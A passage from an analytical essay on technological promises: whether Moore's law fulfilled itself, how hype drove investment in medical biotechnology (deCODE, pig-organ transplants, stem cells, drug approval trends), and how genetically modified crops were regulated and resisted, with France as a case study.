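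Even so, Intel's skilful management of the roadmaps helped it to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*. The history cites a May 2016 trade report whose headline, "Chip Roadmap Reboots", suggests that the arrangement was under strain by then.

### The cost of keeping pace

Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They added up the research spending of more than thirty chip firms and equipment makers, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, even where firms spent some of it on equipment.

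Bloom and colleagues assumed that output grew by a steady 35 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. If growth was steady while research effort rose 18-fold, each unit of effort produced one eighteenth as much growth as before. They estimated that research productivity fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year. Their method treats growth as proportional to effort, so a workforce the size of the one in 1971 would now need about 36 years for one doubling. That figure is too high if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and Bloom and colleagues also ran calculations that allow for this.

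Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version that gave the figure as 25 instead of 18, objects to the word "harder". Each doubling starts from a far higher base, so engineers today add millions of times more density in one doubling than their predecessors did, and it is hardly surprising that this takes more people. The criticism of the word is fair, but it doesn't change how many people each doubling now requires.

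The rising effort is some evidence that companies treated the law as a target. If progress at this rate had come naturally, the same effort each year would have been enough. Instead, companies kept raising their spending by roughly enough to hold the rate steady, as if they had a deadline. But a fast-growing market would also have given them the money and a reason to spend it, so the spending figures don't show whether they were trying to keep up with the law or to win customers.

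### How far belief can go

A transistor doesn't work any better because people expect it to. More generally, Felin and Foss (2008) argued in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* that objective reality and human nature limit which theories can fulfil themselves, and that the effects of false ones are small and soon fade. They were responding to three management scholars who had claimed that economic theories can make people more selfish by teaching them to expect selfishness. For example, economists have long built models in which people know all their options and the consequences of each, but the influence of economics hasn't given anyone that knowledge.

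Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009) replied to this criticism in *How and Why Theories Matter*. They agreed that not every theory can fulfil itself and gave three conditions for self-fulfilment. People must know the theory and be able to act on it. They must also change their practices, organisations or equipment in ways that make it more likely to come true. The theory's supporters need enough power to bring about those changes. Ferraro and colleagues conceded that self-fulfilment almost certainly does not extend to planetary movements or chemical reactions, but insisted that nobody can know in advance where the limits of social life lie.

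Much of the quarrel concerned the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Felin and Foss held that the formula influenced the market because it came closer than its rivals to what options were really worth. According to Ferraro and colleagues, its prices at first differed widely from those in the market. The fit improved when traders received printed sheets of calculated prices and, later, software containing the formula, but worsened after the stock market crash of October 1987. This sequence looks like self-fulfilment, although traders could also have learned from the sheets what options were worth. Felin and Foss repeated in a rejoinder, *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds* (2009), that their opponents ignored "the boundaries of possibility".

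Moore's law falls on both sides of the distinction that Ferraro and colleagues drew. Physics determines how a transistor behaves, but how fast companies shrink it depends on their spending, which depends partly on what they expect. Much of the industry expected charge-coupled memories to succeed, but that did not stop radiation from disturbing them. Expectations could, however, influence progress toward finer lines. Moore pointed out in 1975 that the lines on the latest chip were 5 micrometres wide, and he expected no basic problems until they were down to about one. Engineers could only find out what was possible below that by trying, and the forecast gave their employers a reason to pay for the attempts.

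Felin and Foss say that theories affect the world when they are true. That claim is hard to apply to a forecast about the chip industry's own progress. In 1975, it was not yet settled whether the number of components on a chip would double every two years, because that depended partly on what companies did next.

### What would have happened without the forecast

Moore himself gave the best reason for doubt in an interview with Fortune (2002). He said that the law had not been the driving force at Intel at first. The company had moved its technology forward as fast as made sense, and the results had followed much the same curve anyway. Intel had really started pushing only over the last few generations, he said. If he remembered correctly, the trend was already there before anyone treated it as a target.

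*Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, which draws on Moore's papers and on interviews, argues instead that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors, first at Fairchild and then at Intel. The two accounts may be compatible, since Moore could have used the forecast to win over customers and suppliers long before his own engineers treated it as a deadline. But they date the start of the law's influence many years apart, and any estimate of that influence depends on when it began.

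The dates also count against the strongest claims for the law's influence. Moore's article appeared in 1965, so it cannot have caused the growth between 1959 and 1964, which was about twice as fast as the rate that later made the law famous. The roadmaps may have helped sustain a pace that would otherwise have slowed, but they did not create it.

Wally Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, explains the steady pace differently. According to the trade magazine Bits&Chips, he attributes it to the learning curve found in most manufacturing industries. Costs fall as companies gain experience, as the invented binder's did with each doubling of output. If output grows at a steady rate, costs fall at a steady rate too, and the graph looks the same as it would if everyone were working to a timetable.

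The two explanations predict different things when sales slump. If Rhines is right, progress should slow, because experience builds up more slowly. If firms are working to a date, they should try to keep to it and accept lower profits for a while. One could test this by comparing the pace of progress in good and bad years, before and after the first roadmap. Company records would also help if they showed that managers had sped up or postponed projects to meet the roadmap's dates.

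Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that scarcely any published research examined what causes the pattern. Mollick's own history shows how the law changed and became established, but doesn't measure its effect. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort but did not try to estimate how much of it the forecast prompted. People in the industry widely believe that Moore's law made itself true, and the claim is plausible, but it rests mostly on their testimony. A cautious estimate is that the forecast helped firms time their investments from the 1990s onwards, and that chips would have improved enormously without it.

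### Why a shared date was useful

Chip companies and their suppliers could agree on what to measure. Engineers at rival firms could check a component count, and they could test whether a memory chip held the 64 megabits it was supposed to. The measure was imperfect, as the switch between memory chips and microprocessors shows, but it left much less room for argument than "better computing" would have.

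Companies in the industry also found out quickly when a forecast was wrong. A new generation of chips came every few years, and each had to work in mass production and sell. A supplier that had believed a bad forecast lost one round of investment and could adjust before the next. Moore could correct his own forecast after ten years because he had data for the whole period.

The firms had different interests but wanted to be ready by the same date. Toolmakers needed customers for their new machines, and chip companies needed the machines to compete. None of them could gain much by pretending to be ready, because a machine had to work when the customer switched it on. Intel could influence the timetable but needed the other firms to meet it.

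Finally, the target was physically achievable. In 1975 engineers expected no basic obstacle until the lines on chips were several times finer, and they could get there in steps, selling the results of each step to pay for the next. Few technologies can be improved this way. If car makers had resolved in 1975 to double the top speed of a family car every two years, a car that did 150 kilometres an hour would have had to reach 4,800 by 1985, which no roadmap could have made possible.

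## Medical biotechnology and the sale of promised cures

A chip company that promised a 64-megabit memory had to deliver it within a few years, and its customers could check whether it had. A new medicine usually takes more than a decade to develop, and most candidates fail. For much of that time, nobody can tell which candidates are good, so investors, patients and ministers have to act on promises for far longer. Medical biotechnology has therefore become the standard example of a promissory economy, in which investment, careers and company value are based on promises of future products.

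The biotechnology industry made large promises from the start, based on recombinant DNA, a set of techniques for moving genes between organisms so that, for example, bacteria make a human protein. According to *On Slicing an Obvious Salami Thinly* (2013), a history of the early industry, business enthusiasts and the US Congress's technology analysts expected these techniques to end drug companies' long decline and revive American manufacturing. When scientists finished the first draft of the human genome, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said its implications would "far surpass even the discovery of antibiotics", according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

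### How a company with no product can be worth money

*The future is now*, a chapter by the health activist network People's Health Movement, describes how venture capitalists typically fund a young biotechnology company. They provide money in return for a stake and, usually, a say in running it. The company often has no drug in trials and no income, but it has a patent on its early research, which taxpayers may have funded. The investors hope to sell their stake within six to ten years, to another buyer or on the stock exchange, so they may sell long before anyone knows whether the drug works.

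A simplified example shows how this can be profitable. Suppose a company has an idea for a drug that would be worth 2 billion euros if it reached the market in ten years. Investors think it has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and they want a return of 10 per cent a year. Leaving aside the cost of the trials, the company is worth about 39 million euros today. Two years later an early trial goes well and the chance rises to 10 per cent. The company is now worth about 93 million euros, and the first investors can sell for more than twice what they paid, although the drug will still probably fail.

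Nobody in this example has cheated. But suppose the true chance was only 2 per cent, and the founder persuaded investors that it was 5. He would have raised the company's value from about 15 million euros to 39 million. If the drug then failed, nobody could prove that he had exaggerated, because a drug with a 5 per cent chance also fails 19 times out of 20. To find out whether founders in general exaggerate, someone would have to follow a hundred such companies and see whether they produced five drugs or two.

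The chapter quotes at length from a 2006 book on the industry by the anthropologist Kaushik Sunder Rajan, who argues that nobody can understand genomics without studying the markets in which it develops. In his account, a biotech company makes money now from its vision of what medicine will become, whether or not that vision comes true. The vision also creates customers. If a test can reveal the diseases a healthy person may one day get, everyone becomes what he calls a "patient-in-waiting", who might buy the test and then a drug to prevent the disease.

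The People's Health Movement concludes that speculative investment in biotechnology doesn't depend on companies delivering anything. That is true for an investor who sells in time, but someone still owns the shares when a trial fails. If no company ever produced a drug, investors would eventually stop paying for a 5 per cent chance of one. Some companies did produce very profitable drugs. According to Health Imaging's *Global biotech sales jumped 12.5% in 2007 to $75B*, 22 biotech products each brought in more than a billion dollars that year.

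A 1995 American law gives companies' "forward-looking statements" some protection from lawsuits by disappointed investors. Brown quotes a January 2000 press release from PE Corporation, the parent of the genome company Celera. It ends with a notice that words such as "believe" and "expect" mark such statements. The notice then lists risks, including that Celera's business plan has no precedent. The company could thus make a confident forecast and disclaim it in the same press release.

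Brown also rejects the common complaint that journalists are to blame for hype. Scientists who hedge their findings in a journal article often drop the hedges in the press release their own institution writes about the work.

### Iceland's shares and Iceland's genes

The company deCODE Genetics set out to find the genes behind common diseases by studying the people of Iceland. Brown, drawing partly on work by the anthropologist Mike Fortun, explains how deCODE's supporters justified the commercial use of the country's genetic register by promising Icelanders privileged access to new drugs and a share of the profits. To win over voters, the government pushed for them to be able to buy deCODE's shares on the grey market, where shares are traded unofficially before an exchange lists them. Many Icelanders invested large sums. By 2003, when Brown was writing, the listed shares had fallen to less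 than a tenth of their original value.

deCODE was only partly to blame for the fall in its share price. The Nasdaq index, which is dominated by American technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, so an Icelander who bought a broad selection of technology shares at the peak would also have lost most of the money. But some of deCODE's Icelandic shareholders probably wouldn't have bought technology shares at all if their government hadn't encouraged them.

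People who sold deCODE shares before the listing received a far better price than the buyers could get later. The buyers bore the loss, while the government gained public support when it needed it and the company gained the cooperation of a population whose blood samples it wanted. Brown quotes a Guardian commentator who found the buyers' position especially poignant because, with their leaders' blessing, they had given the company their genes as well as their money. People whose genetic data have already been used in research cannot withdraw as easily as an investor can sell a bad share.

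Icelanders had been told to expect new drugs, but by 2010 deCODE's name was on deCODEme, a genetic test sold online to consumers. Fortune's *The great DNA letdown* (2010) reported that nobody had scientifically validated most of the tests offered by deCODEme and its rival 23andMe, and that even valid tests usually revealed only a slightly higher risk of disease. Exceptions included tests for some cancers and for macular degeneration, which causes blindness. Time magazine had named 23andMe its innovation of the year in 2008, but only 35,000 customers had signed up. Fortune also quoted Francis Collins, the former leader of the Human Genome Project, who maintained that the research still held promise.

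### Two promises about the genome

Pharmacogenomics, the study of how people's genes affect their response to medicines, is part of genomics, the wider field of sequencing and analysing genes. Supporters of genomics made two promises about medicines. The People's Health Movement describes the first, that patients would get new drugs tailored to their own genes. *The Impact of Genomics on Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a University of York research project description, includes the second, that drug companies would find new products more efficiently. Many companies at the time had few new drugs in development and were about to lose important patents.

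The two promises can lead to different research. For patients, one of the most useful projects might be to find out why a cheap old drug harms a small minority of those who take it. A company has little reason to pay for that, because it would gain nothing new to sell. It would rather use genetics to find targets for new drugs, or to pick trial volunteers who are likely to respond. Even then it faces an awkward choice, since a test that identifies the right patients also reduces the number of people who will buy the drug.

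According to the York researchers, all the major drug companies had adopted genomics by the end of the 1990s, although social scientists had done very little to check whether it made drug discovery more efficient. A biotechnology researcher whom Brown and Michael interviewed a few years later said that the industry was spending "a gigantic fortune" on pharmacogenomics and that it was not yet clear how useful it was. The companies may have been right to invest before there was evidence, since a firm that waited for proof might have fallen well behind its rivals. So their spending, like that of the dairy company at the membrane meeting, is only weak evidence that they believed the promise.

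The tobacco industry also had a reason to support genetic research, since it would rather have people look for the cause of cancer in their genes than in cigarettes. The People's Health Movement cites the campaign group GeneWatch UK, which says it has documented how tobacco companies promoted the theory that a smoker's risk of lung cancer lay in their DNA. If that account is right, it is an extreme case of Joly's point that whoever offers a solution also defines the problem.

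### Pig organs by 1996

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people, appealed to surgeons because there are never enough human organs. But the human immune system can destroy an ordinary pig organ within minutes or hours, a reaction called hyperacute rejection. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped to prevent this by breeding pigs with added human genes, which would make their organs less foreign to the immune system. Brown and Michael report that this revived xenotransplantation after it had fallen into almost complete disrepute, and that a leading British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996.

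About ten years later, they asked researchers, surgeons and officials to recall that time. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at fifty. Several people had believed that hyperacute rejection was the only serious obstacle. Once researchers began to overcome it, they found that the immune system also attacked the organ in other ways.

By then the promise had also influenced investment, and Novartis, a large drug company, had put money into Imutran, the British firm developing the pigs. One interviewee pointed out that the industry had a commercial reason to believe in more transplants, because it would profit from the drugs that transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems. The promise also affected who sat on the government's advisory committee. An official told Brown and Michael that it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist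 or neurosurgeon, because everyone was thinking about whole organs. The committee therefore had no specialist in brain diseases, although animal cells might have been useful in treating them.

The promise also helped to justify experiments on monkeys. Brown reports that some of the primate research of the mid to late 1990s was among the most severe that British law allowed. Regulators weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit to people, so an inflated forecast can lead them to approve an experiment that they would have rejected given an accurate forecast. One member of the committee thought this had happened, and said that people often played down the harm and "grossly overestimated" the benefits.

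Brown uses van Lente's idea to explain how the work at Imutran ended. As doubts about a technology grow, its promoters have to make stronger claims to keep their supporters, until they can no longer do so and confidence collapses. Novartis withdrew its funding almost overnight, just as reports leaked out that negative findings had been concealed. The sequence fits van Lente's account, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which Novartis stopped paying for the project because the results were poor.

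Clinical trials of kidneys from gene-edited pigs began in 2025, almost thirty years later than the British company had expected. The promoters of the 1990s were right that pig organs might one day be fit to try in patients. But most people who needed a kidney in 1996 could not wait that long, so for them the promise was false.

### Remembering one failure while promoting the next

Brown and Michael studied how people use their memories of failed promises. They call recalling what one used to expect "retrospecting prospects", and using those memories to make new forecasts "prospecting retrospects". Almost everyone they interviewed told the same story about pig organs, one of early promise followed by disappointment. The interviewees disagreed about whether the story applied to embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body and had become the new hope for repairing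 damaged organs.

A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation did not expect stem cells to run into obstacles on the same scale. Putting a pig's kidney into a person went "against basic biology", he said. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Scotland, known for its work on cloning, thought that stem cells would hit the same "brick walls". He thought the need to raise money pushed people in every new field to exaggerate.

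Brown and Michael explain the difference using MacKenzie's "certainty trough". People who produce scientific knowledge tend to be unsure of it, because they have seen experiments go wrong. Those who only use it are more confident, while outsiders and competitors have their own reasons for doubt. Scientists who start companies and make bold claims for them are an obvious exception. Brown and Michael argue that these scientists are cautious as researchers but confident as entrepreneurs who need investors.

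The theory is plausible, but a handful of interviews is weak evidence for it. The surgeon had considerable experience of immunology, so he was hardly a distant user of other people's knowledge. Brown and Michael also point out that these statements are performative. A sceptic who says that stem cells will fail makes research on them slightly harder to fund, just as the surgeon's optimism makes it slightly easier.

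It also isn't clear that remembering a failure makes people better at forecasting. The chair of a national kidney patients' organisation said patients thought stem cells had overtaken animal organs, which seemed reasonable at the time. But for kidneys, it is pig organs that have so far reached clinical trials. The Roslin researcher came closer, as he thought xenotransplantation might return in a second phase, but only with new people and more robust technology.

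In 2004, Californians approved 3 billion dollars for stem cell research over ten years, according to MercatorNet's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, an article critical of the plan. The plan's backers used an economic analysis that put the state's return at between 120 and 236 per cent. A precise percentage is much easier to use in a campaign than the same analysis's warning that it was uncertain "whether or when" stem cells would fulfil their promise.

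### What false hope costs patients

Patients help research by lobbying politicians, donating tissue and money, and volunteering for trials. Researchers also use patients' stories to win support for work that might otherwise meet moral objections. Brown cites a sociological study on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease. For the people in that study, taking an active part in the science meant posting promising findings in an online forum and often giving part of their income towards a cure.

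He and Michael also held a discussion with people who had Parkinson's disease and might have benefited from stem cells or animal tissue. One man said friends kept telling him about the latest breakthrough. He would find the information, read it, and then never hear of the treatment again. Another accepted that scientists had to publish in medical journals but thought they should not tell the public until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. He thought this would be far better for patients psychologically.

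His rule would be hard to follow, because researchers rarely know that a treatment is 18 months away until the last trials are nearly over. It would also deprive young companies of the publicity they use to raise money. A more workable rule would require every announcement to state how many stages of testing remained and what share of treatments at that stage usually succeed. Patients could then see that most of the breakthroughs in the news would never reach a hospital.

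Disappointment can also change the politics of patients' organisations. A British official told Brown and Michael that kidney patients' associations had pushed very hard for pig organs at first, but lowered their expectations and stopped campaigning when they learned about the obstacles. The official said that by then they were better informed than most lay people.

Brown and Michael's main criticism is that entrepreneurs benefit as soon as the share price rises and can move on to another field when expectations fade, while investors, patients and public officials are left with the failure. Entrepreneurs therefore have little reason to restrain their claims. This applies more to serial founders than to scientists who spend a whole career on one disease and whose reputations suffer when their field disappoints, but serial founders probably raise more of the money.

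### Counting the drugs

In *The myth of the biotech revolution*, Nightingale and Martin (2004) compared several kinds of output with spending on research and development to see whether medical biotechnology as a whole had overpromised. They concluded that output had not kept pace with spending, and saw the slow, step-by-step spread that is normal for a new technology rather than a revolution. Their article came out of the York project, which was designed to cover 1975 to 2001. Martin had also written about pharmacogenomics with Adam Hedgecoe, and complained that hype and unsubstantiated claims surrounded genetic technologies.

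According to MercatorNet, Nightingale and Martin found that regulators approved about as many new drugs in 2002 as twenty years earlier, although worldwide research spending had risen tenfold. On those figures, research spending per new drug also rose about tenfold. American consumer prices almost doubled over the period, so even if the tenfold figure isn't adjusted for inflation, the real increase was more than fivefold.

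Hopkins, Martin and colleagues repeated the argument at greater length in *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2007). They argued that the evidence did not support the idea of a revolution in either healthcare or economic development, and warned governments not to base policy on the idea of such a revolution.

Comparing two single years can mislead, because the number of drug approvals varies widely from year to year. *Timelines of translational science*, a study of 138 drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2014, counted 37 approvals in 2012, 20 in 2013 and 38 in 2014. Comparing 2013 with the year before or after would suggest a collapse or a boom. Comparing averages over several years at each end would be more reliable.

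The number of approvals can also stay level while the kinds of drugs approved change. BioPharm International's *Biopharmaceuticals approval trends 2005* estimated that about one new drug in four was by then a biopharmaceutical (an engineered protein, an antibody or genetic material). If the total had stayed level since the early 1980s, when there were hardly any such drugs, approvals of conventional drugs must have fallen by about a quarter. The York researchers themselves wrote that chemistry had been bringing decreasing returns since the 1970s, so biotechnology may have made up for a decline in conventional drugs. That would have been a valuable contribution, though much less than the revolution ministers had announced.

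Defenders of the industry preferred to look at biotech companies on their own. An opinion piece in GEN (2007), a trade magazine, cited figures showing that publicly traded biotech firms had cut their inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug from 2 billion dollars in 1985 to 1.2 billion in 2004. The figures came from the business scholar Gary Pisano, who had himself concluded that the industry's business models had worked poorly. The 40 per cent fall was a real improvement, but a great many companies still spent their investors' money without producing a drug.

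The growth in patents looks much more impressive. *Relating business model innovations and innovation cascades*, which reviews the dispute, describes that growth as spectacular but adds that patents are good indicators of invention, not of innovation. They are an especially poor guide to results in a promissory economy, because a young company needs a patent to attract investors whether or not it produces a medicine.

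Drug counts also have a weakness, because a minor variation on an old product counts as much as a cure. Critics could point out that, according to BioPharm International, only five of the ten biopharmaceuticals approved in 2005 were genuinely new, and a single substance, the blood hormone erythropoietin, accounted for almost a third of the sector's sales. GMWatch's *Disappointing biotech*, a campaign group's summary of a BMJ article, reports that most of the new products were variations on existing drugs, and that most were no less toxic than conventional ones but generally cost more. *Current Status of Biopharmaceuticals*, however, estimated that some 250 million people had received such drugs. The industry has therefore clearly delivered something, even if it was not what the early enthusiasts had promised.

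### What arrived later

The number of new biological drugs rose after the critics published. *Trends and Perspectives of Biological Drug Approvals by the FDA* counted 90 approvals in the United States from 2015 to 2021, or about 13 a year, compared with 2 to 8 a year in earlier periods. Many of these drugs are antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, such as a molecule on a cancer cell. In 2017 American regulators approved the first treatments that re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder. Gene therapy has also produced approved treatments, though Thrasher (2005), in *Gene therapy*, feared that inflated hopes would overshadow its real advances.

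Fierce Biotech's *Biotech products big pharma clinical pipelines have grown dramatically* reports a Tufts University analysis, which found that the number of biotech products on sale rose from 13 in 1989 to 210 in 2012. The number in clinical trials rose from 355 in 2001 to 907 in 2012, but the industry's financing grew from 10.5 billion dollars to 103 billion over the same period. The number of products in trials per billion dollars of financing therefore fell from 34 to 9. Enthusiasts and critics can both cite this analysis accurately by choosing different figures from it.

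Nightingale and Martin had said that people overestimated both the speed and the extent of biotechnology's effects. They were right about the speed. Nightingale told MercatorNet in about 2004 that technologies typically take 50 to 80 years to produce economic effects. Scientists developed recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, so by his estimate the effects would come between the early 2020s and the early 2050s. The antibody drugs and gene editing arrived roughly when he would have expected, or a little early.

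Governments greatly increased their funding for cancer research in the 1970s, but for several decades the number of new cancer drugs did not rise in proportion. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* concludes that successful drugs appear only once the research behind them has reached a certain maturity, and that the delay is predictable. However, it draws this conclusion from drugs that did arrive, and in 1990 it would have been hard to tell a slow field from one that would never produce anything.

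The critics' claims about the extent of the change look weaker. Biological drugs have become a major part of medicine, and anyone who took the word "myth" in 2004 to mean that this would never happen was mistaken. Nightingale predicted that stem cell research would at best make the last ten years of people's lives "a little more comfortable", at great expense. That description is too dismissive of medicine that can free a young person from the pain of sickle-cell disease. He made a stronger point when he said that California could do more for its people's health by spending the money on other things, since a new drug does little for patients who cannot afford basic care.

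He also argued that hype was a sign that biotechnology was not revolutionary, because people with a revolutionary technology would be too busy making drugs and money. This doesn't follow, because even a revolutionary technology needs backers before it works. He and Martin made much the same point in their article. According to BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, they thought the industry's emergence had "rested heavily on the creation of these high hopes".

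If so, the promises may have helped to bring about the drugs that eventually came, and more modest claims might have delayed them further. Nobody knows by how much, because no comparable industry raised its money honestly and slowly. Most of the people who lost money or waited for treatments also did not benefit from the drugs. An Icelander who sold deCODE shares in 2002 at a tenth of their earlier price gained nothing as an investor from the antibody drugs of 2015, and the man with Parkinson's disease had asked only to hear about treatments he might live to use.

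## Genetically modified crops, regulation and lock-in

When scientists learned to move genes into crops in the 1980s, governments had no routine for testing the results like the clinical trials they required for new medicines. They first had to decide whether the plants were a new kind of thing that needed its own safety law or ordinary crops bred in an unusual way, and promoters of the technology had reasons to argue for both.

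Transgenic crops carry genetic material from a species they could not normally cross with. Most of those that farmers have planted since the mid-1990s survive a weedkiller, make a bacterial protein that poisons certain insects, or do both. The promises were much broader. Joly writes that promoters in the 1980s offered genetically modified organisms as the solution to world hunger and many deadly diseases, and later to global warming as well. Molecular biologists were also eager to present conventional plant breeding as an old technology that could not be improved further.

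### New to the patent office, familiar to the safety regulator

Promoters of genetic modification told investors and patent offices that it was a breakthrough, but told worried citizens that humans had been changing the genes of plants for thousands of years. This is a clear case of the double story that Joly criticises. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, explain that either story is hard to give up because a promise gains legitimacy by offering something very different from what exists, but gains credibility from experience, which nobody has of something radically new.

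American judges and officials eventually endorsed both stories. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric could patent a bacterium he had modified to break down crude oil. The majority reasoned that he had made an organism markedly different from any found in nature. Joly notes that they quoted Hamlet on why people might prefer the problems they know to unknown ones. But they ruled only on what patent law covered, and left Congress to weigh the dangers of genetic research. Later decisions extended such patents to plants.

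Six years later the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It considered existing laws broadly sufficient, so the framework divided the new products among the agencies that already regulated food, pesticides and plant pests. Officials were to judge a product by its properties and intended use, and genetic engineering was not in itself a reason for stricter treatment.

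In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out a similar idea for food called "substantial equivalence". A company compares the nutrients, known toxins and allergens in its new food with those in the conventional version. If the two match, regulators treat the new food as equally safe. If they differ only by one added protein, the safety tests concentrate on that protein. Critics complained that nobody had defined how different two foods could be and still count as equivalent.

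The two descriptions can both be true because they answer different questions. Suppose a company adds a bacterial gene to a soybean so that it survives a weedkiller. A patent examiner asks whether anyone has made such a plant before and whether making it took any invention. A food regulator asks whether the beans are more dangerous to eat than other soybeans. The plant can be new even if its beans are no more dangerous.

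Promises to investors and assurances to regulators conflict when they concern the same property. A company that tells investors its soybean will change how a continent farms cannot also tell regulators that planting it will matter no more than planting any other variety. The beans may be similar as food, but farmers will spray the fields differently, and a chemical analysis of the beans can't show how the weeds will respond. Claims about control raise a similar problem. According to Joly, promoters presented genetic engineering as much cleaner and more precise than breeding, and relied on a picture of genes that has since proved largely inaccurate. If an inserted gene behaves less predictably than they claimed, both the sales pitch and the argument for light testing are weaker.

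### The maize that was to treat cystic fibrosis

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which thick mucus blocks the pancreas, so many patients can't digest fat properly unless they take enzymes. French developers engineered maize to make one such enzyme, gastric lipase. Joly reports that when activists opposed the crop, their critics accused them of keeping a treatment from sick children.

The accusation assumed that the children needed the enzyme, that there was no other good way to make it, and that the risks of growing the maize were small. Joly writes that alternatives to the plants later came to light, and that people had to take seriously the danger of pollen spreading. Maize pollen travels on the wind, so the medicine could end up in maize that a neighbouring farmer grows for food.

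Joly's only source for the case is a report by activists, who had an interest in finding alternatives. An alternative can also be slower or more expensive, so the case doesn't prove that the opposition did patients no harm. He mainly objects that promoters used the hope of a treatment to make genetic modification in general more acceptable, although weedkiller-resistant maize doesn't treat cystic fibrosis. It would have been fairer to ask the developers to show that maize was the best source of the enzyme before asking the activists to justify the children's wait.

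### Two kinds of maize in France

Genetically modified maize never became established in France. Joly and Le Renard compare it with hybrid maize, which spread across the country after the Second World War. Farmers grow hybrid maize from seed produced by crossing two separate lines.

The promise of hybrid maize was modest. Between 1948 and 1952 the government wanted to raise yields from 1.5 to 2 tonnes per hectare and the planted area from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares, which would together produce about 65 per cent more maize. Farmers' leaders, public plant breeders and civil servants all backed the plan, but some farmers saw no point in growing more than they already did. Organisers held village contests that showed the hybrids next to traditional varieties, and Joly and Le Renard think these were very persuasive, whatever their scientific quality. Fertilisers, machines, bank credit and high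 prices also helped. The first farmers to switch made money, their neighbours copied them, and production rose far beyond the original expectations.

Genetically modified maize arrived with much grander promises and at a worse time. After the "mad cow" crisis of 1996, consumer groups, supermarkets and even France's most powerful farmers' union worried about new technology in food. The Confédération paysanne, a union critical of globalisation, linked the crops to junk food, global companies and the decline of small farms. European agriculture already produced surpluses, so many French people saw no need for higher yields. Promoters insisted that there was no alternative. Joly and Le Renard argue that this strengthened the opposition, because people joined it to keep alternatives possible.

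The promise-requirement cycle then worked against the promoters. Public debate turned to labelling and to whether modified and ordinary crops could grow in the same area. This created requirements that nobody had in mind when developing the crop. The modified maize now had to be kept from pollinating other maize, and farmers would have to keep set distances between fields.

Opponents also objected that farmers would depend on a few big seed companies. Farmers who grew hybrid maize already depended on bought seed, because hybrids lose much of their vigour when replanted. The choice of supplier may have made the difference. France's public agricultural research institute had bred hybrids suited to French conditions, whereas Monsanto, the American company most closely associated with modified crops, had become a symbol of what the protesters disliked.

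### How a research portfolio becomes locked in

French farmers could refuse a seed, but they had little say in what plant scientists studied. In *How agricultural research systems shape a technological regime that develops genetic engineering*, Vanloqueren and Baret (2009) looked for lock-in within the mix of projects that research systems support. They compared genetic engineering with agroecology, which designs farms around ecological processes, for example by mixing crops so that a disease spreads less easily. They concluded that several influences on researchers' choices reinforce one another and hold agroecology back.

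Funding priorities are one of these influences. A ministry that wants research to make national companies more competitive will find a new seed easier to support than a new way of arranging fields. European policy documents show this preference. Joly quotes the Aho Report, written for the European Commission in 2006, which called for an "innovation-friendly market" for business and for action on intellectual property. The European Environment Agency's *Hungry for innovation* likewise traces the direction of agricultural research to incentives that policymakers set at the highest levels. These documents are good evidence of what governments wanted, but not of how individual grant committees chose between projects.

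Patents have the same effect. Joly observes that scientists need intellectual property rights, often at a very early stage, to turn their reputation into money. Suppose a patented gene earns farmers an extra 40 euros per hectare and the company charges them 20 for it. On a million hectares, the company receives 20 million euros a year. A better planting pattern might earn the same farmers an extra 60 euros per hectare, but they can copy it from a neighbour, so its inventor receives nothing. A private partner will therefore pay for research on the gene, although the planting pattern is worth more to farmers. If the ministry also favours projects with private partners, public money will go to the gene too.

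Publication adds to the pressure, because a laboratory may be able to report on a new gene within two or three years, while a six-year crop rotation has to run at least once before anyone can judge it. A young scientist on a three-year contract therefore has good reason to work on genes. Scientists' habits of thought also matter, and Vanloqueren and Baret include these cognitive and cultural routines among the influences they list. For example, someone trained to find the gene behind a trait is likely to see a crop disease as a genetic problem.

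These mechanisms are plausible, but Vanloqueren and Baret describe their influence without measuring it. Tools for reading and changing DNA also became much cheaper and more powerful over the same decades, and would have attracted researchers under almost any funding rules. One could test the argument by checking whether, among old grant applications that reviewers had rated equally, genetic projects won funding more often than agroecological ones. This test would still miss the agroecologists who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

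### Did the crops spread because they worked?

Defenders of the crops explain their success more simply. Farmers in the Americas and Asia bought the seed year after year, usually at a higher price than ordinary seed, and would have stopped if it hadn't paid. In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of many earlier studies and concluded that, on average, the crops had raised yields and farmers' profits and reduced pesticide use. If that is right, a large part of the research money went to something useful.

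Such averages can overstate the benefit of a new seed, because farmers who adopt it early tend to be better informed and better equipped than their neighbours and might have produced more anyway. Studies that compare the same farm before and after the change, or different fields on the same farm, reduce this problem more than studies that simply compare adopters with everyone else. Averaging across crops also obscures differences between them. Insect-resistant cotton can save a farmer several sprayings, while a weedkiller-tolerant soybean is designed to be sprayed.

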